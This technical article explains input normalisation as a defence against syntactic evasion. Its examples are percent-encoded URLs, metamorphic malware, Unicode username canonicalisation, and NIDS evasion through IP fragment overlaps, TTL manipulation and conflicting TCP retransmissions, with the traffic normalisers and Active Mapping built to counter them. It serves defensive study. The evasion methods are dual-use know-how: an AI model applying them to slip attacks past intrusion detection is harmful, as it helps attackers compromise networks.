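# Normalisation and canonicalisation of inputs as a defence against syntactic evasion

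## What syntactic evasion is and how a canonical form counters it

Normalisation, or canonicalisation, converts data that can take several forms into one standard form. In computer security, it defends against syntactic evasion, in which an attacker changes the form of an attack but not its effect, so that a detector fails to recognise it. Web servers, operating systems and human readers accept many versions of the same input. If a detector recognises only some of those versions, the attacker can use one of the others. A normaliser is a program that converts each input to the standard form before the detector examines it, so the detector receives the same form whichever version the attacker chose. Engineers apply the technique to network traffic, web requests, program code and compressed or encrypted files, and researchers have more recently applied it to inputs for machine-learning classifiers.

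Detectors that rely on signatures are the most exposed to syntactic evasion. A signature is a fixed pattern, such as a byte string, that identifies a known attack. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, gave an example that later writers kept using. It concerns "phf", a phone-book program that came with early web servers and had a serious security hole. A request for it looks something like "GET /cgi-bin/phf?", so a network intrusion detection system (NIDS), which inspects traffic for attacks, searches the data for the substring "phf" and raises an alarm when it finds one. Most commercial systems of the time worked this way.

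Choosing the string for a signature to match is awkward even when no attacker is trying to evade it. Rain Forest Puppy, who wrote the web scanner whisker, described its evasion features around the end of 1999 in *A look at whisker's anti-IDS tactics*, and pointed out there that the short signature "/phf" also matches a harmless request for "/phfiles/phonefiles.txt". The longer "/cgi-bin/phf" avoids that false alarm but misses requests for the phf program if an administrator has installed it in another directory. False alarms cause enough trouble that signature writers tend to choose long, specific strings, which give an attacker more places to make a change that prevents a match.

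### Eight spellings of one request

Web addresses allow such changes through percent-encoding. Under the RFC Editor's *RFC 3986*, the 2005 standard for the syntax of these addresses, a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits stands for the character with that numeric code. The mechanism exists for characters that an address cannot otherwise contain, such as the space (%20), but it works for ordinary letters too: "p" is %70, "h" is %68 and "f" is %66. An attacker can write each of the three letters either way, independently of the other two, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 2³ = 8 spellings:

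phf, %70hf, p%68f, ph%66, %70%68f, %70h%66, p%68%66, %70%68%66

Each character of "phf" in a web address can be written literally or percent-encoded, which gives eight spellings. A web server that decodes the address runs the same program for all eight, but a search for "phf" in the raw traffic finds only the unencoded one. A string of k characters has 2ᵏ such spellings, so the ten characters of "cgi-bin" and "phf" together have 1,024.

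These counts are low because the hexadecimal digits may be upper or lower case, so that %6e and %6E both mean "n", and because some servers ignore the case of letters in file names. In *Protomatching Network Traffic for High Throughput Network Intrusion Detection*, Rubin, Jha and Miller list four spellings of "d" for such a server (d, D, %44 and %64) and six of "n". Each letter of "phf" has four spellings on the same server, so the whole name has 4³ = 64.

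The number of spellings grows too fast for a defender to write one signature for each. A defender can instead widen the signature, replacing each letter with a pattern that matches all its encodings, or decode the traffic first and keep the single signature "phf". In the notation of Rubin and colleagues, decoding first means that an input w matches when N(w) belongs to L(S), where N is the normalising function and L(S) is the set of strings that the signature S describes. The widened signature matches the same inputs without a separate decoding step. Rubin and colleagues wanted to use it for speed, because the open-source NIDS Snort was spending about 30% of its time analysing and normalising harmless web requests. But with the more complicated signatures included, the widened patterns did not fit into two gigabytes of memory. Their final version uses shorter widened patterns as a quick filter,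 then applies ordinary decoding and matching to whatever passes. It made Snort up to 49% faster.

Decoding the input first is the older and more common defence. Rain Forest Puppy already called the plain encoding trick nearly obsolete, because every worthwhile detection system had begun to decode addresses. The network company Cloudflare documents the same step in its current service, which turns encoded letters and digits back into plain ones. But *Suricata evasion, starring URL decoding* (Bowes, 2025) warns people who write signatures for Suricata, a detection system in use today, that its decoding is "more complex than you think", and mentions a "huge list" of ways around its rules.

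### Equivalence classes and canonical forms

Writing "%70" for "p" is a semantics-preserving transformation, a change to an input that doesn't alter what the input does or what it means to its receiver. Program code allows many more. In *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues show a short program that behaves identically after each of three successive transformations. A "for" loop becomes a "while" loop, one printing command replaces another, and the numbers 0 and 1 become "false" and "true".

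They describe the attacker's options as a relation R, a set of pairs (x, z) in which a single permitted change turns x into z. The attacker may make any number of changes in any order. An equivalence class is a set of inputs that can all be turned into one another by the transformations under consideration, and x ~ z means that x and z are in the same class. The eight spellings of "phf" form one class if percent-encoding of letters is the only transformation under consideration. Adding a useless function call to a malicious program preserves its behaviour, but if the attacker is not permitted to remove calls, the longer program cannot be turned back into the shorter one, so the two are not in the same class.

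The canonical form, or normal form, is the one member chosen to represent the class, here "phf". A normaliser N maps an input to its canonical form, exactly or approximately.

Let f be any detector, run on N(x) instead of x. If N is exact and x ~ z, then N(x) = N(z), so f(N(x)) = f(N(z)) and every input in the class gets the same answer. This holds whether f is a substring search or a neural network, and even if the attacker has a copy of both f and N. The answer can still be wrong. A detector with no signature for "phf" will miss all eight spellings.

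The class also depends on the receiver. On a Unix server "/PHF" and "/phf" are normally two different files, while on a Windows server they are the same one.

### What to ask of a normaliser

A good normaliser has five properties:

1. It preserves meaning: N(x) ~ x.
2. It sends equivalent inputs to the same form: if x ~ z, then N(x) = N(z).
3. It keeps different inputs apart: if N(x) = N(z), then x ~ z.
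4. It changes nothing on a second pass: N(N(x)) = N(x). Mathematicians call this idempotence.
5. It always finishes.

Normalising program code can easily change its meaning. In *Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting*, Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues (2006) studied W32.Evol, a virus that rewrites its own code as it spreads. Among other changes, it inserts an instruction that loads a number into a register (a storage slot in the processor) whose contents the program no longer needs. A normaliser can delete that instruction safely. If the program does need the number, however, the deletion changes what the program does, which can make malicious code harmless or harmless code malicious.

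The same virus shows how equivalent inputs can end in different forms. Suppose three instructions load 4 into a register, push the register onto the stack, then load 9 into the register, and nothing later uses the 9. One clean-up rule shortens "load 4, push the register" to "push 4". Another deletes a useless load that comes directly after "push the register". If the deletion happens first, the result is "push 4". If the shortening happens first, it removes the text "push the register", so the deletion rule no longer matches and the useless load stays. Walenstein and colleagues therefore require confluence, meaning that the order of the rules must not affect the final form. An extra rule that deletes a useless load after "push 4" fixes this case.

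A normaliser can also make the opposite mistake and merge inputs that mean different things. Converting every address to lower case is correct for a Windows server, but for a Unix server it confuses two files and may raise an alarm over the harmless one. Decoding too much can also merge different addresses. A slash separates the parts of a path, while an encoded slash (%2F) is data inside one part, so under the RFC Editor's standard, replacing one with the other gives an address that is not equivalent. Under the same standard, software that compares addresses should strictly avoid false matches and tolerate some missed ones. That suits a browser cache, where a false match could bring up the wrong page. For a NIDS, a missed match can be a missed attack, so its designers have some reason to merge more freely and accept the false alarms.

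Attackers could once take over accounts at the music service Spotify because its function for canonicalising usernames could give a different result when applied a second time. The function was meant to prevent "BigBird" and "bigbird" from belonging to different people. But it converted ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, written in small raised capitals, to "BIGBIRD", and converted "BIGBIRD" to "bigbird" on a second pass. An attacker could register the raised-capitals name, because nobody held "BIGBIRD", and then request a password reset link, which went to the attacker's own email address. When the attacker used the link, Spotify's software ran the function again, got "bigbird", and set the new password on the victim's account. The function was reliable only for characters in version 3.2 of the Unicode standard, and a Python upgrade had silently removed the check that rejected all others. Spotify fixed this by running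 the function twice and rejecting any name for which the two results differed.

Percent-decoding has the same weakness if a program decodes everything. The code for the percent sign is %25, so "%2570" becomes "%70" on the first pass and "p" on the second. The standard therefore forbids decoding the same string twice. Its normalisation rule decodes only letters, digits and four punctuation marks. Because %25 stays encoded, applying the rule again doesn't change the result.

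A normaliser that unpacks archives until nothing packed remains may never finish. research!rsc's *Zip Files All The Way Down* (2010) presents a zip file whose only content is an exact copy of itself, so the unpacker never reaches the end. One reader's computer had opened 963 layers when the reader stopped it. Antivirus programs commonly limit the depth of unpacking, but they then need a rule for files that reach the limit. If they treat such files as harmless, an attacker only has to hide the malicious file below the limit.

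Some of the five properties follow from others. Suppose that N preserves meaning and sends equivalent inputs to the same form. Since N(x) ~ x, both must have the same canonical form, so N(N(x)) = N(x). And if N(x) = N(z), then x ~ N(x) = N(z) ~ z, so N never merges inputs from different classes. An exact normaliser therefore only needs to preserve meaning, send equivalent inputs to the same form, and be guaranteed to finish. The other properties are still useful as tests, because engineers often cannot check meaning directly (no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing), but they can run N twice and compare the results.

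A weaker normaliser is enough for some uses. A NIDS that inspects a lower-case copy of a request and then discards it does not need the copy to work as a request. A device that forwards the traffic it rewrites, such as the normaliser that Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) proposed in *Network Intrusion Detection*, must produce traffic that still works.

A normaliser N that replaces every input with the empty string makes any detector f perfectly robust, because no attacker can change the verdict. Equivalent inputs share a form, a second pass changes nothing, and the program finishes at once. But f(N(x)) is the same for every x, so the detector flags either all traffic or none. Wang and colleagues describe the problem using the set of inputs the attacker can turn x into and the set of inputs that N maps to the same form as x. The detector is certain to be robust at x when the second set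 contains the first. Accuracy suffers as the second set grows beyond that, because it begins to include inputs that should get a different verdict.

### What the attacker knows, and what the normaliser covers

An attacker who does not know about the normaliser may waste effort on spellings that decoding will erase. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, including the normaliser, and designs the attack against it, for instance by running a copy of N and inspecting its output. If N is exact and the attacker uses only transformations that N covers, this knowledge does not help, because every variant reaches the detector as the same string.

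An attack inside the normalised set uses only transformations that the normaliser N undoes, and an attack outside it uses at least one that N does not undo. Early users of the whisker scanner were outside the set almost by accident. Many signatures began with "GET", the usual command for fetching a page, but whisker sent "HEAD", which asks only for the page's headers. The reply was enough to show whether a vulnerable program was present. According to Rain Forest Puppy, detection systems that expected "GET" missed the scans, and percent-decoding would not have helped them.

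Wang and colleagues tested this distinction on classifiers that identify the author of source code. The attack software could apply 42 transformations, and the normaliser handled 35 of them. An attacker restricted to those 35 did only slightly better with knowledge of the normaliser than without it. With all 42 available, the informed attacker did much more damage. An approximate normaliser has a further weakness. It may handle a transformation in most cases but still miss an unusual combination, and an adaptive attacker can search for one.

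That experiment concerned learned classifiers, which differ from signatures in ways that affect normalisation. An analyst writes a signature for a known attack, and it either matches an input or does not. A learned classifier gets its rule from labelled examples and combines many features into a score. A change of form may therefore shift the score without changing the verdict, and an attacker can keep rewriting the input until the verdict changes. The normaliser also has to process the training examples, since otherwise the classifier would be trained on one kind of input and used on another.

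The syntactic form of a program can also help a classifier detect malware. Wang and colleagues describe two interchangeable library functions, one open to anyone and one that requires authentication. Most malware writers use the open one for convenience, so its presence is a good clue for a classifier until an attacker makes the effort to use the other. A normaliser that treats the two functions as the same prevents this evasion but also removes the clue, which is one source of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in learned detectors.

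## Removing ambiguity from network traffic

Percent-encoding changes the text of a request, but an attacker can also leave the text alone and change how the network carries it. Computers send data over the Internet in packets, each made up of a header, which holds addresses, lengths and other control fields, and a piece of the data. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves packets from machine to machine. Routers, which pass packets from one network to the next, can cut a packet into fragments if it is too large for a link, and an offset in each fragment's header gives its place in the original. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) works on top of IP and turns packets into a continuous stream. It numbers every byte so that the receiver can put the data back in order. The receiver acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender retransmits the rest. Every IP packet has a time-to-live (TTL), a counter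 that each router lowers by one. When the counter runs out, the router discards the packet, which keeps packets from circling for ever.

A NIDS receives copies of these packets and has to rebuild the stream exactly as the host (the receiving machine) does. Otherwise, the text it searches will differ from the text the host acts on.

### Insertion and evasion

Ptacek and Newsham described two forms of syntactic evasion that cause a network intrusion detection system (NIDS) and the receiving host to read the same traffic differently. In an insertion attack, the NIDS accepts a packet that the host rejects, so the attacker can add characters that only the NIDS reads. In their example, the host receives "GET /cgi-bin/phf?" while the NIDS reconstructs "GET /cgi-bin/pleasedontdetectthisforme?". The letters p, h and f are still there but no longer adjacent. In an evasion attack, the host accepts a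 packet that the NIDS rejects, so the NIDS misses part of the request and may be left with "GET /gin/f".

Insertion works against a NIDS that is less strict than the host, and evasion works against one that is stricter. Tightening the checks to stop insertion can therefore make evasion possible. The NIDS is safe from both attacks only if it accepts exactly the packets that the host accepts. Ptacek and Newsham argued that a passive monitor cannot determine which packets those are.

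Ptacek and Newsham listed nine ambiguities that a network intrusion detection system (NIDS) cannot resolve from the packets alone. Two depend on the layout of the network. If there are routers between the NIDS and the host, an attacker can set a packet's time to live (TTL) so that it reaches the NIDS but expires before the host. The attacker can also send a packet that is too large for a later link and set its don't-fragment flag, so that a router discards it instead of splitting it. One ambiguity depends on how an administrator has configured the host, and six depend on the host's operating system, for example on how long it keeps an incomplete set of fragments. Even a NIDS with all this information could go wrong, because a host that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally accept.

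Overlapping data causes much of the ambiguity. Two fragments can cover the same positions in a packet but contain different bytes, and two TCP segments (the pieces of the stream that TCP puts into packets) can overlap in the same way within a stream. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the bytes that arrived first. Linux let newer bytes overwrite older ones in some positions. Solaris 2.6 always kept the older bytes when it reassembled fragments, but sometimes kept the newer ones when it reassembled a TCP stream. An attacker who knows which rule the host follows can arrange the pieces so that the host assembles the attack and the NIDS assembles something harmless.

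Ptacek and Newsham then tested four commercial products: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and Network Flight Recorder (NFR), which was a general monitoring engine rather than a finished NIDS. Each of their 27 tests sent the "phf" request in a different way to a machine running FreeBSD. They used the data FreeBSD reconstructed as the reference for what a NIDS should have found. All four products detected the request in its plain form but missed it in every fragmentation test that the researchers could run on them, even when the fragments arrived in order and did not overlap. NFR could reassemble fragments, but it did not search the TCP streams inside them.

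Three of the tests show that the products erred in different directions. One test used a packet with a wrong TCP checksum. A checksum is a number computed from a packet's contents that lets the receiver detect damage. Hosts discard packets with wrong checksums, so a NIDS should too. Another test put the request in the packet that opens the connection. TCP allows this, but programs rarely do it.

| Product | Found the attack in ordered fragments | Ignored data with a wrong TCP checksum | Found the attack in the opening packet |
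|---|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | no | no | yes |
| NetRanger | no | no | no |
| SessionWall-3 | no | yes | no |
| NFR | no | no | yes |

SessionWall-3 was the strictest of the four. It verified checksums correctly but ignored valid data in the opening packet. RealSecure and NFR read that data but accepted packets that the host would have thrown away. Ptacek and Newsham warned against ranking the products by number of failures, because a single bug could make a product fail a group of tests.

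Vendors could fix faults such as a missing checksum test, but overlaps are harder to fix and still cause problems. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) compared three widely used NIDSs (Snort, Suricata and Zeek) with recent versions of Windows, Linux and other operating systems. Two pieces of data can overlap in nine ways, depending on where each starts and ends and which arrives first. Each NIDS reassembled some overlaps differently from the operating systems, which left it open to insertion and evasion. Windows and Linux had also changed their rules for IP fragments since 2005, when other researchers published the tests on which Snort and Suricata base their settings.

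The standards for TCP and IP version 4 still do not specify which bytes a host should keep when pieces of data overlap. IP version 6 has banned overlapping fragments since 2017, but Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data*, cite tests in which no version of Linux, Windows or BSD complied. Their own tests used up to three overlapping pieces and found 15 different behaviours among 23 implementations. A NIDS that applies one fixed rule will therefore be wrong about many hosts.

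### Rewriting the traffic for monitor and host alike

Handley and colleagues proposed placing a device called a traffic normaliser on the path into a site, ahead of both the NIDS and the hosts. All incoming traffic has to go through the normaliser, which rewrites ambiguous packets before passing them on.

The device resolves any overlap before the traffic reaches the NIDS or the host. Both receive the same result, so it does not matter how the host would have resolved the overlap.

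An exact normaliser preserves meaning, but a stream with conflicting data has no single meaning, because different hosts would interpret it differently. The normaliser can only select one interpretation and produce traffic that every host interprets that way.

Another group developed the same idea at the same time. Malan, Watson and two colleagues presented a "protocol scrubber" in 2000, and *Protocol Scrubbing* (Watson, Smart and colleagues, 2004) described a later version. Both groups used conflicting TCP retransmissions as their main example.

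In an example from Handley and colleagues, the attacker leaves a gap in the stream, so the host has to hold whatever comes after it. The attacker then sends two different letters for each of the next four positions. Packets in this network need a TTL of at least 20 to reach the host, so the attacker gives only one letter of each pair a TTL that high.

| Position | Arrives first | Arrives second | Host reads, without a normaliser | NIDS and host read, behind a normaliser |
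|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n (TTL 17) | r (TTL 23) | r | n |
| 2 | o (TTL 21) | i (TTL 15) | o | o |
| 3 | c (TTL 19) | o (TTL 20) | o | c |
| 4 | t (TTL 21) | e (TTL 17) | t | t |

Without a normaliser, the host reads "root", the name of the administrator's account on Unix systems. The NIDS is nearer to the attacker and receives all eight letters, so it cannot determine which of the 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations the host read, such as "root" or "nice". Knowing the distance to the host would not always help, because if the attacker gave all eight packets a high TTL, the result would depend on which copies the host's operating system kept. A NIDS could follow every reading in parallel (bifurcating analysis), but the number of readings doubles with each additional position that has two possible letters.

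The normaliser stores the data it has forwarded until the host acknowledges it. When the second packet for position 1 arrives, the normaliser replaces the "r" with the stored "n" and forwards the packet. It does the same at the other positions and raises any TTL that is too low. Only "noct" can then reach the NIDS or the host. In this case, this also spoils the attack, because "noct" is not the name the attacker wanted to send. A correct TCP sender always repeats the same bytes, so the replacement does not affect it.

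The scrubber resolves a similar conflict the other way. In an example from Watson and colleagues, an attacker sends a harmless username after a gap, then fills the gap and sends "root" in the same positions as the first username. The scrubber discards any data that comes after a gap, including the first username, so the host and the NIDS both receive "root". The attacker's login attempt gets through, but the NIDS can now detect it. Discarding data after a gap saves memory, but honest senders have to retransmit more whenever the network loses a packet.

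A simpler response would be to raise an alarm whenever data conflicts. Ptacek and Newsham thought this was better than nothing, but the administrator would learn from it only that somebody may be attacking, not what the attack is. Handley and colleagues added that harmless traffic also contains conflicting retransmissions and overlapping fragments, because some network software has faults, so alarms about these would often be false.

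### One header field at a time

Conflicting retransmissions are only one source of ambiguity. To find the others, Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers field by field. For each field, they considered its possible values, what those values mean and how an attacker could exploit them. They then worked out what a normaliser could do about it and what harm that would do to legitimate traffic.

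The normaliser reassembles fragmented packets before forwarding them. If the internal network requires smaller packets, it splits them again into fragments that do not overlap. The standard allows routers to reassemble packets, although they seldom do, so this does not disrupt legitimate traffic. The normaliser needs memory to hold incomplete packets. It also discards fragments that would extend a packet past the limit of 65,535 bytes, since oversized packets can crash some hosts.

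**Time-to-live (TTL).** Handley and colleagues considered having the NIDS measure its distance to every host and ignore packets that could not get that far. At a large site this would take a lot of memory, and the measurements would be temporarily wrong whenever a route changed. The NIDS could also watch for the error messages that routers send when a TTL runs out, but routers limit how many they send. The normaliser instead raises any low TTL to a value greater than the longest path inside the site, so that no packet expires on the way to its host.

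Raising the TTL at the normaliser breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that sends packets with TTLs of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and identifies each router on the path from the error message it returns. The packets no longer expire at the routers inside the site. Raising the TTL could do more harm if a routing loop passes through the normaliser, because packets get a new TTL on every circuit and can go round for ever, using up the available bandwidth.

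The normaliser clears the don't-fragment flag on incoming packets so that a router inside the site will fragment a large packet instead of discarding it. This interferes with path MTU discovery, which a sender uses to find the largest packet that every link on a path can carry. The sender sets the flag on its packets and reduces their size if a router reports that one was too large. Once the normaliser clears the flag, routers fragment large packets without reporting them, so the sender keeps sending them and the connection may slow down. Handley and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be serious on many networks. Watson and colleagues called clearing the flag controversial and let administrators disable this step.

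A fragment with the don't-fragment flag set is contradictory, so the normaliser discards it. Handley and colleagues expected this to do no harm to legitimate traffic, since the standard doesn't allow such packets, but some legitimate systems do send them. DragonFly BSD's guide to PF, a firewall with a "scrub" option based on the same principles, warns that some computers send these fragments when they share files over the Network File System. PF rejects them unless the administrator selects an option that deals with the flag. Some multiplayer games also have trouble connecting through PF when scrubbing is on. The guide still recommends scrubbing in all other cases.

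Handley and colleagues were more cautious with a header bit that the standard reserves and requires to be zero. Some machines may discard a packet with this bit set, while others accept it. The normaliser clears the bit and forwards the packet. If a future protocol gives the bit a meaning, connections that use it will lose the new feature but continue to work.

Handley and colleagues normalised some fields even though they knew of no attack that used them. For example, IP headers can end in padding, which receivers ignore. They found it hard to see how anyone could exploit this padding, but their normaliser sets it to zero anyway. They reasoned that packets can be manipulated in so many ways that they were bound to overlook some attacks. An unforeseen attack still fails if the normaliser has already removed the variation it depends on.

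Applying this policy everywhere would have a drawback, since a field that looks useless today may matter later. Explicit congestion notification, which was new in 2001, uses two header bits to let routers report congestion without discarding packets. Some firewalls of the time did not recognise the bits and dropped any packet that had them set, which gave attackers another way to control which packets arrived. The normaliser can clear the bits on connections that have not agreed to use them, without harming either end. It can also prevent connections from agreeing to use them, but those connections then lose the benefit. Handley and colleagues made most of their normalisations optional for such reasons. They thought network designers undervalued the original meaning of protocol fields and might sacrifice it for short-term convenience.

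An attacker who wants to exploit differences between operating systems usually has to find out which one the host runs. Programs such as nmap do this by sending unusual packets and comparing the replies with a database. Watson and colleagues therefore extended their scrubber to traffic leaving the site. The scrubber puts the optional fields of TCP headers in a fixed order, shortens certain error messages to the same length and adds a random number to the sequence numbers of each connection. In a test on a machine running FreeBSD 2.2.8, nmap identified the system correctly without the scrubber but suggested 14 incorrect operating systems from three vendors with it.

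### Attacks on the normaliser

Normalising a field often requires no memory of earlier packets, but reassembling fragments and checking retransmissions require it. An attacker can try to exhaust that memory. If this happens to a passive NIDS, the network continues to work and attacks pass unobserved, so Ptacek and Newsham call such a system "fail-open". Traffic must pass through a normaliser, so it can fail closed by discarding packets when it runs short of memory instead of forwarding them unchecked. An attacker may then overload it to cut off legitimate users.

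Floods of fragments are fairly easy to handle. An attacker can send large numbers of fragments without completing a packet, but the normaliser limits the memory it uses for fragments and discards the oldest when it reaches the limit. The fragments of a genuine packet tend to arrive close together, so an attacker would need a very high rate of traffic to push them out. IP does not guarantee delivery, so its users already have to cope with occasional packet loss.

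TCP is harder to protect because the normaliser needs a record of every open connection. An attacker can try to exhaust its memory by opening thousands of connections, sending packets that belong to no connection, or connecting to a real server and sending a burst of data without waiting for acknowledgements, since the normaliser has to store that data. Handley and colleagues' normaliser therefore monitors its memory use. It normally creates whatever records it needs, but if memory use suggests an attack, it creates a record only when a host inside the site sends a packet for that connection. Outsiders cannot easily make internal hosts send packets for connections that do not exist. Some legitimate traffic slows down until the attack ends. Overloading the processor is less effective because the normaliser still removes the ambiguities, though it forwards packets more slowly.

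#### Unreliable resets

The normaliser must also determine when to delete its record of a connection. TCP connections usually close with messages that both sides acknowledge, but either side can end one with a reset, which the other side does not acknowledge. An attacker can send a reset that expires before it reaches the host, or one that the host's operating system rejects. If the normaliser deletes its record in response, the attacker can continue the connection, and the normaliser no longer has the information it needs to interpret the traffic. If it ignores resets, it accumulates records of dead connections, because resets are common in ordinary traffic.

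Handley and colleagues solved this problem with a probe. Suppose A sends B a reset. The normaliser forwards it and then sends B a "keep-alive", a packet with no data and a sequence number just below the next one B expects. TCP requires B to respond:

- If the connection is still open, B sends an ordinary acknowledgement, and the normaliser keeps the record.
- If B has closed the connection, B sends a reset. Only then does the normaliser delete the record.
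- If the network loses the probe or the reply, the normaliser keeps the record. It may waste some memory, but the attacker gains nothing.

The normaliser sends no probe after B's reset, because the two ends could otherwise keep exchanging resets. An attacker who controls only A cannot produce the reset from B that would delete the record. The method fails if A and B cooperate, but they could then hide their messages from any monitor, for instance by encrypting them.

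#### Cold start

A normaliser that restarts loses its records of open connections. Handley and colleagues called this the cold-start problem and expected it to occur regularly, because administrators have to restart monitoring systems to change settings or recover memory. An attacker might also cause a restart by exploiting a bug, or keep a connection open until one happens.

The scrubber required every connection to begin with the usual opening exchange. This was safe but disruptive, because restarting the scrubber shut down all connections already in progress. Watson and colleagues admitted that this created a severe denial-of-service vulnerability and suggested using Handley and colleagues' method instead.

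That method uses the keep-alive probe again. When a packet for an unknown connection comes from inside the site, the normaliser trusts it and creates a record. When one comes from outside, the normaliser removes the data, lowers the sequence number by one and forwards the result as a keep-alive, without storing anything. If the host has such a connection, it sends an acknowledgement, and because this comes from inside the site, the normaliser creates a record. The sender never receives an acknowledgement for the removed data, so it sends the data again and the connection resumes. If the host has no such connection, it replies with a reset or not at all, so a flood of packets for nonexistent connections uses no memory.

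The probe cannot recover everything the two ends agreed when they connected. TCP receivers use a 16-bit field called the window to announce how much data they can accept, and they discard anything beyond it. Fast connections over long distances need larger windows than 16 bits allow, so the two ends can agree at the start to multiply the value by a fixed factor, which they never repeat. After a restart, the normaliser cannot work out the window's true size, and so cannot tell which data the host will discard. Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way to infer the factor. A site can store it somewhere that survives a restart, or have the normaliser forbid this scaling on all connections, which slows down those that need it.

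### Ambiguities that remain

A sender can use the urgent pointer in the TCP header to mark part of the stream for special attention. Suppose the sender transmits "robot" and points to the letter "b". Programs set to keep urgent data in the stream receive "robot", while those set to receive it separately read "root" in the main stream. This setting is inside the host and cannot be determined from the packet. The normaliser could pick one reading with "noct", but it cannot do so here because both readings are legitimate and a program set up for the other would receive the wrong data.

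Handley and colleagues did not think this ambiguity mattered much in practice. In every protocol they knew of, a program chose one way of handling urgent data for the whole connection. The NIDS can therefore follow both readings in parallel, and an attacker cannot create more readings by sending more urgent data.

*On the Implementation of the TCP Urgent Mechanism* (Gont and Yourtchenko, 2011) later updated the standard to say that urgent data should stay in the stream, which makes "robot" the correct reading. According to Gont's announcement of the document, it also recommends against using the mechanism at all. However, a program that still takes urgent data out of the stream will read "root", so a NIDS cannot rely on the standard alone.

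A normaliser placed outside the NIDS cleans incoming traffic before the NIDS examines it, but traffic from inside the site reaches the NIDS first. An internal machine can therefore still use the original ambiguities to attack outside targets. Closing this gap requires a second normaliser on the inner side of the NIDS, or a single device that combines the normaliser and the NIDS.

Handley and colleagues also limited themselves to IP, TCP and two related protocols, because a NIDS cannot track the state of every application on every host. Their normaliser does not change the eight spellings of "phf", so software that understands web addresses has to decode them.

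### Coverage and speed

Handley and colleagues identified 73 normalisations, with 24 for IP, 38 for TCP, and 11 for UDP and ICMP combined. Their program, norm, implemented 54 of them in about 4,800 lines of code. Most of the odd packets it was meant to correct rarely occur in real traffic, so the researchers wrote an editor for recorded packets and used it to create test cases. They tested each normalisation separately, inspected the output by hand, and ran it through norm again to confirm that a second pass changed nothing. These tests show that norm rewrites packets as intended, but the researchers did not measure how many evasion attempts it would stop when placed in front of a NIDS.

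Handley, Paxson and Kreibich measured the speed of their traffic normaliser, norm, on a computer that cost less than $1,000. They used 100,000 packets recorded on the Internet link of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, about 88% of which were TCP. They excluded the time spent receiving and sending packets by having norm read them from one area of memory and write them to another.

| Task | Packets per second |
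|---|---|
| Copying the packets without examining them | 727,270 |
| All checks, with the TCP headers replaced by UDP headers | 378,000 |
| All checks on the original packets | 101,000 |
| All checks, with every TCP packet sent twice | 60,220 |

Normalising real traffic was about seven times slower than copying it. Most of the extra time went on TCP, for which norm has to keep records and make many more checks. The researchers concluded that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a link carrying 100 megabits per second in each direction.

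Norm made 111,551 changes to the IP headers of these 100,000 packets, more than one per packet on average, even though little of the traffic was likely to be hostile. Most of these changes were simple, such as raising the TTL or clearing the don't-fragment flag. Norm made only 757 changes at the TCP level. The side effects on traceroute and path MTU discovery matter because they affect ordinary traffic, not just the strange packets that attackers send.

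Fragments slowed norm far more than anything else. The researchers cut almost every packet in the recording into tiny pieces, producing about three million fragments, and shuffled them. When they shuffled fragments within groups of 100, norm produced 9,989 complete packets per second. With groups of 2,000, it produced 4,829, about a twentieth of its normal rate, and had to hold 335 incomplete packets at once instead of 70. Handley and colleagues thought such severe fragmentation unlikely except during an attack, which would force the normaliser to discard some fragments.

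Watson and colleagues tested their scrubber on a faster network with one-gigabit-per-second links. It was only slightly slower than a computer that forwarded the same traffic without inspecting it. The scrubber saved work by storing data from just one side of each connection and leaving retransmission and timing to the two ends.

Memory becomes a larger problem as links get faster, because more unacknowledged data is in transit at any moment. Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson (2008) found that a normaliser which stores all of this data needs too much memory on high-speed links. Storing only a hash of each segment, a short number computed from its contents, takes much less space. But a TCP sender can divide the stream differently when it retransmits, and the hash of a whole segment cannot be used to check a piece with different boundaries. A normaliser that stores only hashes therefore cannot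 check every retransmission for conflicting data.

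## Modelling the receiving machine instead of rewriting traffic

A NIDS can also leave ambiguous traffic unchanged and try to interpret it as the receiving host will. This requires no device in the path of the traffic and does not disrupt legitimate connections. But the packets alone do not determine how the host will interpret them, so the NIDS has to track several possible interpretations at once or learn about the host in some other way.

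### Following every reading

In bifurcating analysis, a NIDS that cannot determine which of two readings the host will use splits its record of the connection in two and analyses each copy separately. Handley and colleagues describe a case where this works well, in logins over Telnet, an old protocol for accessing remote machines. On some of these machines the Backspace character erases the last letter typed, and on others the Delete character does. The NIDS keeps one record for each possibility. One of the two stays correct for the whole login, however many letters the user erases, so the NIDS never needs a third.

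The number of readings grows only when the ambiguities are independent. Suppose that n positions in a stream have two possible letters each, and that the host's choice at one position reveals nothing about its choice at the others. Every reading of the first n − 1 positions can continue in two ways at position n, so each new position doubles the total:

2 × 2 × … × 2 (n times) = 2ⁿ

The four positions of the "root" example give 16 readings. Twenty positions give more than a million and thirty give more than a billion, which take the attacker only sixty one-letter packets. Each position doubles the number of readings, so doubling the memory of the NIDS lets it follow only one more position. Paxson (2007), in *Re: Preventing layer 3/4 evasions*, called the method "fundamentally limited" for this reason.

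A NIDS that knew the distance to the host and the host's rule for repeated data could follow a single reading.

### Active Mapping

Umesh Shankar and Vern Paxson proposed a way to collect such facts in advance, which they called Active Mapping, in 2003. It works as follows:

1. A mapping program sends test packets to each host in the site. Some of them measure the path to the host. Others contain overlapping pieces with different bytes, and the host's reply shows which bytes it kept.
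2. The program stores the results as a profile of that host.
3. When the NIDS meets an ambiguous packet, it looks up the destination's profile and interprets the packet accordingly.

Echo requests, the messages that the "ping" program sends, are convenient for testing overlapping fragments because the host returns the data it received. Aubard and colleagues used them this way in their recent tests of operating systems.

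In the "root" example, a NIDS whose profile includes the host's distance ignores the four packets whose TTL is too low to reach the host, and reads "root", as the host does. If the attacker gives all eight packets a high enough TTL to reach the host, the NIDS instead needs the host's rule for repeated data. A host that keeps the older letters reads "noct", and one that keeps the newer letters reads "rioe".

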